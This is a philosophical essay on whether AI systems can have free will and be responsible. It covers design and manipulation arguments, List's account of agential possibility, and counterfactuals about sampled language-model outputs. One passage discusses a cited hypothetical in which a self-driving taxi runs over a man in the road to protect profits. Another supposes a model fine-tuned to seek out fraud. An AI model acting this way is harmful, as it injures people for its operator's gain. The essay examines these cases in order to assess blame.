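Courtenage argues that adding randomness would not help make a machine responsible, because its designers decide that it will use randomness and which options it selects from. If he is right, drawing a language model's next word at random does nothing to make the model responsible. Letting a machine rewrite its own code would not help either, since it would evaluate possible changes using its original design. However, Courtenage allows that a very general design might leave enough freedom for responsibility. He imagines a robot whose broad aim is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how to do this from happy people. He suggests there could be a threshold below which a designer's influence is too weak to excuse the machine, but he does not say where it would be.

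Whether design excuses a machine may also depend on the kind of blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) compares a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Because stopping would reduce profits and nobody is watching, each runs over a man lying in the road. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that the taxi, like the driver, shows a lack of good will, and that this is enough for one kind of blameworthiness. We can judge the taxi's conduct ruthless and disapprove of it without thinking the taxi deserves punishment. One could accept this and still agree with Hakli and Mäkelä that the taxi's history rules out a more demanding kind of responsibility.

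### What each reply requires of a designer

Hakli and Mäkelä appeal to compatibilism to defend their view that robots lack autonomy. Gudmunsen (2023) objects in *Artificial Moral Agency* that many compatibilists think Ernie is responsible. Fischer, for example, thinks Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, but is responsible when they program him at the start of his life. To show that robots lack autonomy, Hakli and Mäkelä need a historical condition that ordinary people meet and designed agents do not.

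In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, but that the constraints on designing them are more severe on some replies to design cases than on others. We can work out the main constraints from the replies themselves:

| Reply | Is Ernie responsible? | What the designer must do |
|---|---|---|
| History does not matter | Yes | Give the agent the right capacities and motives |
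| Bypassing matters | Yes, on Mele's and Fischer's views | Also avoid radically overriding its values once it can assess them |
| Control by another agent matters | No | Also ensure that the designer's own actions are not the main source of what it does |

The last constraint is by far the hardest to meet. In the 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen defends a version of it on which an agent is not responsible for an act if the act's causal source, in Deery and Nahmias's sense, is something another agent did, whether or not that other agent intended the result. Ordinary people usually pass this test because their acts have their source in their own reasoning or in drives that evolution gave them. Gudmunsen thinks that all existing artificial systems fail it, and that the best way to build one that passes would be to let it evolve. One drawback, which Gudmunsen accepts, is that someone would count as autonomous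 even if an electrical field had changed them as thoroughly as the psychologists changed Sally.

It is less clear that every trained agent fails the test. Gudmunsen reasons that designers would have adjusted the system to achieve the same purpose if conditions had been different. This is plausible for behaviour that developers aim at and check for. But developers do not aim at everything a model does, and they sometimes try to remove a habit and fail. In those cases, it is hard to say that the developers' actions are more reliably connected with the model's behaviour than its own processing is. If they are not, the odd result is that a model could be responsible for behaviour its developers tried to prevent, while the developers alone would be responsible for behaviour they successfully trained into it.

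### Is training like an upbringing?

Developers usually begin training a language model with random weights. At that stage it has no values to override and no capacity to assess any, so its situation is closer to Ernie's than to Sally's or to Plum's in the first case. But unlike Diana, the developers do not know in advance what the model will do on a particular day years later. Plum's second case is a better comparison, because fallible neuroscientists give him general tendencies. The third case also fits in one respect, because much of a model's early training data is text that many people wrote for their own purposes, and its influence is a little like that of a society. Pereboom would say that these differences don't matter, because he thinks Plum is not responsible in any of the cases. But they do matter if we excuse Ernie because of what Diana intended, since the people who wrote the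 text had no plans for the model.

Parents also shape a child's values before the child can assess them. Gudmunsen thinks this is usually harmless, because parents are not the main source of most of what their children later do, though indoctrination from birth could leave someone without autonomy. Parenting differs from training in two ways that seem important. The child already has drives that her parents did not choose, and as she grows up, her own judgment increasingly affects which of their values she keeps. A training program can keep changing a model's weights regardless of how the model would judge the change.

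This second difference matters most in fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further after it has acquired stable dispositions. Suppose a model reliably refuses to help with fraud and can explain why, and its developers then train it to seek out opportunities for fraud. If we can speak of the model's values at all, this looks like what happened to Sally. The model may not meet Mele's second condition, since it was arguably never responsible for its earlier values, but De Marco notes that Mele suggests the other three conditions are enough to remove responsibility. Most fine-tuning is much milder. For example, training a model to give shorter answers changes it about as much as the subliminal messages changed Carl.

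A value that someone acquires through bypassing can later become her own. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* gives the example of Judith, in whom manipulators implant one very strong desire. She can act on it freely if she later evaluates it and decides that she does not want to change it much, but not if she decides to get rid of it and has had no chance to do so or to learn to resist it. Paul's case is harder to judge because his manipulators also implanted the attitudes he would use to evaluate his new desires.

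Some developers give a model reasons for the values they want it to have. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The previous version listed separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This resembles what good parents do, and it may seem to avoid bypassing, since explanations appeal to a capacity to assess reasons.

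But training on an explanation can change a model even if the model didn't find the explanation convincing, and a bad explanation could work equally well. To find out whether the model's assessment made a difference, developers could train copies of it in the same way on poor arguments for the opposite values. If the copies adopted those values just as readily, the original model's agreement would be no evidence that the training had engaged its capacities. If the copies resisted the poor arguments, or came to hold the opposite values less firmly than the original held its own, the original model's assessment would have played some part in what it came to value. The firm rules are different because a model is supposed to follow them even if it is not persuaded.

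Explanations might also help after training, by giving the model something to examine and criticise. Whether it is then more like Judith or Paul depends on where it got the standards it uses. If those standards all came from the same training as the values it is assessing, its approval of those values means little. But a model that learned from a large and varied body of text before that training has also encountered many arguments against its developers' views, and it may be able to use them.

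## Alternatives at the level of the agent, in people and in trained networks

An agent's history may affect whether we can blame it, but it does not settle whether the agent had alternatives when it acted. Christian List thinks the official could have refused the money even if determinism is true, and that an artificial system could have alternatives in the same sense. Like most incompatibilists, he holds that free will requires the possibility of doing otherwise, but he denies that determinism removes it.

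### What is possible for an agent

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) rejects the conditional and dispositional analyses of ability, partly because of an argument he adapts from Lehrer. Suppose that the official does not try to refuse, and that she cannot refuse unless she tries. It follows that she cannot refuse, but not that she would fail if she tried, or that she lacks a disposition to succeed when she tries. So neither analysis captures what "she can refuse" means. List takes it to mean that refusing is possible for her, and asks which kind of possibility this is.

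Determinism is a thesis about what is physically possible. To conclude from it that only one action is possible for the official, we must also assume that whenever only one future is physically possible, only one course of action is possible for an agent. List rejects this assumption. He thinks that what is possible for an agent depends on her state as our best theory of human agency describes it. That theory, probably some advanced form of psychological decision theory, includes her beliefs, desires and surroundings, but not every particle in her brain.

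List calls this less detailed state the agential state. Any difference in a person's agential state requires a physical difference, but many different physical states can give rise to the same agential state. For example, suppose that the world can be in physical state s1 or s2 at one moment, and that the laws lead from s1 to t1 and from s2 to t2. s1 and s2 differ only in the positions of a few molecules in the official's brain. Both give rise to the same agential state, S, in which she wants the money, knows that taking it is wrong and has not made up her mind. In t1 she takes the money, and in t2 she refuses it.

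| Description | Before the choice | After the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, first history | s1 | t1 |
| Physical, second history | s2 | t2 |
| Psychological | S | She takes the money, or she refuses it |

Each physical state has only one successor, but S has two. List states the point generally by treating a history h as a function that assigns a state to each time, and writing hₜ for the part of h up to time t. A set of possible histories is deterministic if and only if, for any two histories h and h′ in the set and any time t:

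if hₜ = h′ₜ, then h = h′.

The two physical histories meet this condition, because they never coincide. Another function, σ, maps each physical state to the agential state it gives rise to, and σ(s1) = σ(s2) = S. The agential histories we get by applying σ coincide before the choice and differ after it, so they do not meet the condition. An act is agentially possible at t if the agent performs it in some possible agential history that matches the actual one up to t. Both taking the money and refusing it are agentially possible in S.

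This depends on σ. If psychology could distinguish s1 from s2, the agential histories would not branch. List accepts that a deterministic psychology would remove the ability to do otherwise, but he thinks we are unlikely to find one, since studies of genes, upbringing and peer groups usually explain only part of the variation in how people behave. So empirical findings could show that his compatibilism is false.

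If S allows either act, it may seem a fluke which one the official performs. In reply, List points out that decision theory distinguishes the options an agent has from the option it is rational for her to choose. He thinks Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but not while fully endorsing the withdrawal. Luther's stand was not a fluke, because his convictions explain it. This answer works less well for the official, who had reasons on both sides. Nothing in S explains why she took the money instead of refusing it, and in the model the difference comes from a few molecules.

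List also mentions David Storrs-Fox's suggestion that a person is able to do something only if it is agentially possible and she would succeed if she tried. This would exclude lucky results such as rolling a six, but it brings back part of the conditional analysis.

### Whether the other possibilities are only ignorance

Suppose the official in the model was actually in s1. Then she was going to take the money, and it doesn't seem to help her that s2 would also have counted as S. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) makes this objection with the example of a video game. What you see on the screen could come from either of two states of the underlying code that lead to different results, so both results seem open to you. If you found out how the game worked, you would conclude that only one had ever been open, and that you couldn't tell which from the screen.

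In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List answers that we should believe in whatever our best explanations cannot do without, provided it is compatible with the rest of science. Economists need unemployment to explain what happens, which is a good reason to think it is real, even though it does not appear in quantum mechanics. Similarly, if one taxi driver takes List to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day, a physical description of each journey would be enormously complicated and would hardly show what the two have in common. We can easily explain both by saying that each driver understood where List wanted to go and chose to take him there. List thinks such explanations assume that the drivers had other options.

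He adds that agential indeterminism doesn't just reflect our ignorance, because the agential state leaves more than one future open however much we learn about the molecules. He and Marcus Pivato have also described a coherent, though imaginary, world with an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, and so no lowest level that could settle whether the world is "really" deterministic.

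These replies show that a world can be deterministic at one level and not at another. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is formally consistent but argue that it is philosophically inadequate. An incompatibilist can agree that psychology leaves the official's choice open and still ask why that made her able to refuse.

List's case therefore has to depend mostly on the argument from explanation. He discusses a critic who says that to explain a choice we need only the options the agent *believes* she has. He replies that decision theorists normally treat options as really available, and use separate terms, such as "consideration set", for the ones an agent attends to. This seems right. A traveller who has not heard about a rail strike thinks she can go by train, and a good theory should imply that she is wrong. But the conditional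 analysis also implies this, because she would not get there by train if she chose to. So even if decision theory needs real options, it may not need List's account of what makes them real.

List's account also gives him a reply to the Consequence Argument. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument* he says that the argument makes a category mistake by mixing claims about physics with claims about what agents can do. But it seems that these claims can be mixed. As *No Easy Compatibilism* points out, someone who can put an electron into a particle collider by pressing a button may well have a choice about whether it is there. And if nobody has a choice about the physical facts, and those facts settle what the official does, it seems to follow that nobody has a choice about that either. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, builds such a cross-level argument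 within an expanded version of List's framework. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, uses a simple probabilistic model to argue from List's assumptions that physical determinism rules out alternatives for the agent.

In the model of s1 and s2, List can hold the past fixed only as psychology describes it. If the world is deterministic, two physical histories that differ now have always differed. So if the official had refused, the physical past would have been slightly different all the way back, as Dorr holds, although her psychological past could have been exactly the same. List therefore loses part of what made views like his look promising. Elzein and Pernu (2017) explain in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock* that these views seemed to let incompatibilists hold both the past and the laws fixed.

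Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, conclude that List's "compatibilist libertarianism" is really a variety of classical compatibilism, and they don't think this is a serious drawback. They seem to be right on both points. Compatibilists who let the past vary have to say which parts of it stay the same, and List has a principled answer, which is to hold fixed whatever our best theory of agency mentions.

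### Three conditions for an artificial system

The argument from explanation does not mention brains, so it might apply to computers. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that anything has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
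3. **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

The third condition, causal control, involves two counterfactuals. List's intention to vote "yes" causes his arm to go up, in the required sense, if his arm would have stayed down without that intention and would also have gone up in similar circumstances where he had it. The exact state of his neurons meets this test less well, because a slightly different state would also have raised his arm. Likewise, an AI system has causal control if its goals and its representation of the world explain its actions better than the details of its computation do.

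Critics doubt that language models have beliefs, since training only rewards them for predicting text. In response, List follows Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in arguing that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time.

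To decide whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. In a draft of the paper, List (2024) used a stricter test, asking whether this view of the system was explanatorily indispensable. In both versions, free will does not depend on consciousness or unpredictability. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he thinks the choice is still his. He also distinguishes free will from the capacity for moral responsibility, which requires moral understanding as well. On his account, great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack that capacity.

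According to List, a system running a deterministic program could meet the second condition in the same way people do. The program and the exact state of the machine may allow only one next step, but a description of the system's goals and beliefs may leave several open. Any free will belongs to the whole choosing system and not to the computer it runs on, just as a person, rather than her brain, has free will. Many systems act only when prompted, and List compares these to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

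This could make free will too easy to have. A chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores highest, and a thermostat turns on the heating when it "believes" that the room is colder than it "wants". List says that neither has free will, because we can explain both at least as well without mentioning choice. We can describe the thermostat as a simple mechanical device, and the chess computer as a system with a fixed rule that takes it from each position to exactly one next position. List attributes free will only where treating the system as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation.

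The thermostat is an easy case, but the chess computer is harder. In principle, we could also state a fixed rule that takes each state to the next for any deterministic program, including a language model that always outputs its most probable next word. List concedes in a footnote that if we can state the rule only by mentioning what the chess program is trying to maximise, we may not have eliminated choice. Someone playing against a strong program does much better by assuming that it is trying to win than by trying to calculate the rule.

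The difference between the chess computer and a more complex system therefore seems to be how practicable it is to explain each without attributing choices to it. List allows that a system might be so complex that we could not feasibly explain it without doing so. If researchers later learned to explain language models entirely in terms of their internal computations, the models would not lose an ability. List can accept this, because he treats explanatory success as evidence of agency and not as what agency consists in. But the evidence for a model's free will would then be weaker, and he would have to withdraw the claim or find other support for it.

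### Martela's two agents

List leaves open whether any existing system has free will. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses the same three conditions and concludes that some do. He considers Voyager, a real system that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Voyager combines a language model with memory, planning and a way of carrying out its plans, so it can set its own goals and change its tactics when they fail. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain what either agent does is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks this holds broadly for the agents people now build from language models.

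Martela calls this "functional" free will and contrasts it with "physical" free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He does not claim that Voyager has the physical kind, or that it is conscious. List broadly agrees with his approach but would drop the word "functional", because it may suggest a lesser version of something better. For List, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for it to fall short of.

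Voyager is a more important case than the fictional drone, which can show only what would follow if someone built one. Voyager's goals plausibly give the best explanation of its behaviour. But a program that searches for the shortest route also has a goal and compares alternatives, and List classes a smart route planner with chess computers as narrow AI. Either Voyager's flexibility makes it different in kind from a route planner, or Martela has to accept, as List does, that free will comes in degrees and that some systems have only a little.

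He is cautious about what this means for blame. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* he compares an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible, and he thinks the drone's developer is likewise mainly responsible for what it does.

### Sampling and authorship

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that today's language models do not have free will in any sense that matters for responsibility. The argument concerns transformers, the kind of network most of these models use, and relies on two ideas. An agent with *commitments* can answer for its actions, justify them or disown them. A person acts as such an agent when she deliberately deceives a friend, but not when she knocks over a lamp during a seizure. A state has *intrinsic intentionality* if it is about something for the one who has it. When a person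 sees a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog for her, whereas a thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion, and List would resist it mainly at the third and fourth steps.

| Keshet's step | List's likely response |
|---|---|
| 1. Moral responsibility requires an agent with commitments. | He could accept this, since he thinks responsibility requires more than free will. |
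| 2. Having commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. | He could accept this for moral agency, but he requires neither for free will. |
| 3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility. | He would reject this if it means that whatever lacks commitments lacks free will. |
| 4. Transformers lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own, so they lack free will. | He would reject the inference, and he thinks it is largely an empirical question whether they have beliefs. |
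| 5. So transformers are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. | He could accept this about present systems for his own reasons. |

Keshet and List agree that sampling, the random draw that can make a model answer the same prompt differently each time, is not enough for free choice. Keshet argues that randomness adds variation but does not make the system the author of its output, because nothing in the draw amounts to weighing alternatives or committing to one. This argument would also apply if developers replaced the usual random numbers with truly random ones. List also distinguishes randomness from having options. On his account, a model that always output its most probable word could still have alternatives at the level of its goals and beliefs.

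Keshet concludes from the way a transformer computes its output that it does not evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons, and says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the most consistent one. List would answer that we can also describe neurons without mentioning reasons, yet people have reasons. Keshet replies to this kind of argument that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but does not make the beliefs meaningful for the system itself. Keshet bases this on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could have any meaning of their own. So premise 4 is only as strong as these older, much disputed arguments, and the facts about sampling add little to it.

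Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet says that developers use sampling only after training, which is true when a model is learning to predict existing text. But in reinforcement learning, the training program rewards outputs that the model has sampled, so the model's dispositions can depend partly on the results of what it did earlier. Such a model has learned more than the statistics of human writing, though this does not make it the author of its acts.

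In one of Keshet's examples, a model says in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justifies breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. We could test for that capacity by showing the model both passages, asking it to correct whichever it thinks mistaken, and seeing whether it keeps to the correction in later tasks. People contradict themselves too, but we expect them to be able to correct the mistake and keep to the correction.

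### A model that declines a request

An invented case shows how the accounts of ability apply to a trained network. A user asks a language model to write a fake bank message that asks for the reader's password, and the model refuses. It writes convincing business letters every day, so it has the skill. Could it have written the fake message?

On the simple conditional analysis, a model that refused to write a message could have written it if it would have done so had it chosen to. It is hard to find something that counts as choosing. If the choice is the opening of an answer, such as "Certainly", the conditional is probably true, but the choice is already part of the act. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and a sentence there such as "I will write the message" is a better candidate. Developers could insert that sentence and see what the model did next, but the sentence would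 then be theirs, and the model might treat it as a mistake and refuse anyway. The choice might instead be an internal state that works like an intention, but we cannot apply the analysis until someone identifies that state.

Even if the conditional is true, the model may be like Lehrer's man with the red sweets, who could not choose to take one. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) discusses counterfactuals about what a model would have written in response to a different prompt. These don't help either, because they concern how the model responds to other requests, and the question is whether it could have responded differently to this one.

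Under the dispositional test, the model can write the message if it is disposed to write it when it tries. Suppose we make the same request 1,000 times. The model refuses immediately 990 times, starts writing the message 10 times, and finishes it 9 times. If starting to write counts as trying, the model succeeds in 9 out of 10 attempts and seems to have the ability, but if every request counts as an occasion for trying, it succeeds in only 9 out of 1,000 and seems not to. We can tell the golfer's attempt from her success because she swings the club before the ball drops. The model's supposed attempt is the first part of its success, and the 990 refusals do not look like failed attempts.

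The test works better when the obstacle is outside the model. Suppose the model writes the message and a separate filter deletes it before the user sees it. The filter is a mask, like the ropes on the swimmer, and the model keeps its ability to write such messages. But if training has made the model refuse, the test doesn't show whether the refusal is more like a phobia or more like an honest person's values.

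Lewis's reply to the Consequence Argument does not require an act of trying. Suppose the computer is deterministic, including the calculation that generates its random-looking numbers. In the closest world where the model complies, its weights and the request are probably the same as in the actual world. Just before it answers, a tiny hardware event that violates the actual laws of nature changes one of those numbers, and the draw selects "Certainly". The answer does not cause this event, so the model could have complied without having the power to break a law. But a thermostat that left the heating off could have turned it on in the same sense, so Lewis's distinction removes an objection to saying that something had an ability without showing that it had one.

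The distinction becomes unclear if we count the draw as the model's choice, because the choice itself might then be the law-breaking event. This is Beebee's problem about the bidder at the auction. If we agree with Keshet that the draw is not a choice, this problem disappears, but we again have nothing to call the model's choice.

Lewis later proposed that being able to do something means having no obstacle that would survive a slight change, which gives a more definite result. If the model refuses in only half of the runs, a slightly different random number would have led it to comply, so there was no obstacle. If it refuses every time, however we reword the request, its training is an obstacle. But nobody has said what counts as a slight change to a network's weights or to a prompt. Lewis also thought that overwhelming reasons could be obstacles, so his proposal treats a model that refuses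 because it recognises fraud the same as one that refuses because it reacts to the word "password".

We could distinguish these two models by asking for the same message as an example in a course that teaches bank customers to spot fraud. A model that now agrees was probably responding to the harm, while one that still refuses may only be reacting to the word. The result would also matter for List's account. If the best explanation of the first refusal is that the model judged the message would help someone steal, we are treating compliance as an option it rejected. If the word alone explains the refusal, we have no more reason to think the model had a choice than to think the thermostat did.

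## What settles how a trained model would have answered

A model that refused to write a fake bank message might have agreed if the user had asked for it as an example in a course on spotting fraud. This is a counterfactual about a different prompt (the text a user gives the model). It resembles the claim that the official would have refused a smaller bribe, but we know far more about how a model produces an answer than about how an official decides.

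*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. The network uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the sampler picks a special token that ends the answer.

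The weights and the prompt therefore fix only probabilities. Whether anything fixes the answer depends on the sampler.

### When the weights, the code and the seed fix the answer

The simplest sampler always picks the most likely token. Developers get this behaviour by setting to zero the "temperature", which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. Beckers points out that the model is then a function from prompts to answers. We can find out what it would have said to the other prompt simply by giving it that prompt.

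Most systems draw tokens using random numbers, which a computer usually calculates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if someone recorded it, we can run the model on a different prompt with that seed and read the answer. This assumes that the seed would have been the same if the prompt had been different, which is reasonable unless the program computes the seed from the prompt. We might also ask how an answer would have continued if one token in the middle had been different. Restarting the program at that point with the same seed would match the random numbers with the wrong tokens, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step.

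In both cases the counterfactual has the kind of ground Adams asked for. The weights, code and seed all exist, and together with the other prompt they entail the answer, provided the hardware works normally.

### Other people's requests

In practice, the same prompt can get different answers even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text may then differ.

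Engineers at one company gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers shared their first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change a response, especially when a model reasons at length before answering.

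A stranger's request to the same server can change a model's answer about Feynman, so a full description of the model's situation may have to include how many strangers were using the server. This resembles Zimmerman's objection that what the official would do might depend on specks of dust before the Big Bang. But the dust had no effect on her, whereas we can explain step by step how the stranger's request changes the model's answer.

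### When nobody recorded the noise

Suppose the sampler drew at random and nobody kept the seed. We can run the other prompt many times to find out how often the model refuses it. It is harder to say whether the model would have refused it on the one occasion when it received the first prompt instead.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, faced the same problem in medicine. They wanted to know whether a particular patient who died would have lived under a computer's treatment plan. To answer such questions they used a structural causal model, which treats each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For a language model we can write

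T = f(D, U)

where T is the token, D is the set of probabilities that the network computed, and U is the noise. Finding a counterfactual then takes three steps. We infer what we can about U from what actually happened, change the prompt and so D, and compute T again with the same U.

The result depends on f, and many different functions give every token the right probability. Suppose that a single draw decides whether the model refuses. It has a 0.7 chance of refusing the actual prompt and a 0.4 chance of refusing the prompt about the course, and it refused the actual one. Here are three models of the draw:

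1. **One shared number, same order.** The sampler draws a number U between 0 and 1. The model refuses the actual prompt if U is below 0.7 and would refuse the other if U is below 0.4. It refused, so U was below 0.7, and the chance that it was also below 0.4 is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.
2. **Independent draws.** The number used for one prompt has nothing to do with the number that would have been used for the other. The chance that the model would have refused is then 0.40, whatever it actually did.
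3. **One shared number, reversed order.** The model refuses the actual prompt if U is below 0.7, as before, but would refuse the other only if U is at least 0.6. It would refuse both only if U is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the chance is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

The table shows what each model implies for 100 typical draws.

| Model of the draw | Refuses both | Refuses only the actual prompt | Refuses only the other | Refuses neither | Chance it would have refused the other, given that it refused |
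|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.57 |
| Independent | 28 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 0.40 |
| Reversed order | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.14 |

In every row, the model refuses the actual prompt 70 times out of 100 and the other prompt 40 times. Ordinary testing can't tell the rows apart, because each run shows the answer to only one prompt and the next run uses new noise. Any probability distribution over the noise that fits these frequencies gives a chance between 0.14 and 0.57 that the model, having refused the actual prompt, would also have refused the other.

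A sampler that lists the options from most to least likely before drawing would produce this reversed order, because refusing comes first on the actual prompt and second on the other.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) makes the general point that if a process is random, we can often relabel its noise differently for different actions without changing any observable prediction. Only a deterministic process has no noise to relabel.

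### The Gumbel-max method

Oberst and Sontag thought that some of these functions give unreasonable results. In one of their examples, the second of four possible outcomes occurs. A different action would have left the chance of the second outcome at 0.25 and lowered the chance of the third from 0.30 to 0.25. Yet if the sampler uses one shared number and lists the outcomes in numerical order, the third outcome would have occurred instead. If we swap the third and fourth outcomes in the list, the fourth would have occurred.

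They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude the first of these results. Under this condition, if outcome i occurred, the change could have produced outcome j instead only if it would have multiplied the probability of j by more than that of i.

The Gumbel-max method meets this condition. For each token t, the sampler draws a separate noise value gₜ from a certain bell-like but lopsided distribution, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. It then picks the token with the largest value of

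log pₜ + gₜ

where pₜ is the token's probability. Each token wins with exactly the probability that the network gave it. To find a counterfactual, we keep the noise values and change the probabilities. When there are only two options, as in the example of the refusal, this gives the same answer as a shared number in the same order, 0.57.

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the one after it soon changed. Later, Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. The new name had slightly changed the probabilities of later tokens, and these changes added up. In a larger test with 4,000 altered answers,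 reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original on average.

If the noise is lost, we can still work out which values were possible. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws noise values at random from those that would have produced the observed text, then reuses them for the counterfactual. It defends the choice of Gumbel noise with a theorem that if each option gets a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities when there are more than two options. But this assumes that the sampler works by adding noise to scores, which we cannot determine from its outputs. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) considers other ways of pairing the outcomes of two random processes, including one that makes them agree as often as possible.

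Keeping the noise fixed is useful whatever the noise's metaphysical status. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares different models using the same noise, so that no model benefits from better luck, and reaches the same conclusions on standard tests with up to 75 percent fewer samples. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses the method to work out what an AI agent would have done with a different instruction, and *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies it to training agents. In these cases the researchers decide how the sampler works, so their success is not evidence about what would have happened in a past run with an unknown sampler.

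Beckers objects to the method as a general account of counterfactuals. If we describe the computer literally, we have to describe the sampler it actually has, not a more convenient one. If we describe the model as its designers intend, the token itself is random, and there is no hidden noise to hold fixed. The actual refusal then gives us no new information about the other prompt, and the answer is 0.40. Beckers adds that a bias towards similar answers is unhelpful when we want to explain an answer by finding a small change to the prompt that would have made the answer very different.

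*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the Gumbel-max method always makes the token that actually occurred more probable in the counterfactual case. This seems wrong if the token would have meant something different there. The word "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I'd be glad to", so drawing it once is poor evidence that the model would have refused.

### Comparison with undetermined choices

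Which of the three numbers is right depends on what the noise was. If the computer calculated it from a seed that nobody kept, there is a fact about what the model would have answered, and the number measures our uncertainty about that fact. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular library for building these models, uses the Gumbel-max method. If we know that the program used this method, we should say 0.57. Someone who later found the seed could work out with certainty what the model would have answered.

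Now suppose that a physical device produced a truly random number after the prompt arrived. On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where the user typed the other prompt include some where the device gave a different number. If both answers were possible, it is therefore false that the model would have refused and also false that it would have complied. Someone who holds fixed whatever is causally independent of the prompt, as Gallow wants to do with choices, can say that the number would have been the same. The number and the sampler's code would then settle how the model would have answered.

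The official's choice, as libertarians understand it, is more like Beckers's second description. Nobody has found anything in her that works like a random number, separate from her choice and the same whatever the contractor offered. Without it, we can say only that she would have had a certain chance of refusing, which is also what Adams recommends. Those who believe in brute counterfactual facts say there is a further truth about whether she would have refused, but unlike in the case of the lost seed, there would be nothing we could find to settle it.

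The comparison also helps to explain why it seems obvious that Curley Smith, who took a bribe of $35,000, would have taken $36,000. Suppose he had a 0.70 chance of accepting the smaller sum and a 0.72 chance of accepting the larger. If the two outcomes are drawn independently, the chance that he would have taken the larger bribe is only 0.72, even given that he took the smaller one. Counterfactual stability implies that he would certainly have taken it, because the extra money would have made acceptance more likely and refusal less likely. This fits Adams's remark that Smith would have taken the larger bribe partly because he did take the smaller one. But stability gives this result only if something about Smith that day, perhaps his mood, would have stayed the same and had the same influence. A libertarian can accept that his mood affected the chances, but not that it settled what he did.

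### Developers and Molina's creator

Molina's God can decide whether to put the official in a situation, but not what she would do there. Developers can change what a model would do by changing its weights. If it would refuse the prompt about the course, they can train it until it would agree. Counterfactuals about models therefore lack one of the two marks of Molina's counterfactuals of freedom, at least in relation to the models' developers. In this respect, developers are closer to Báñez's God, who knows what people would do because he decides how to move them.

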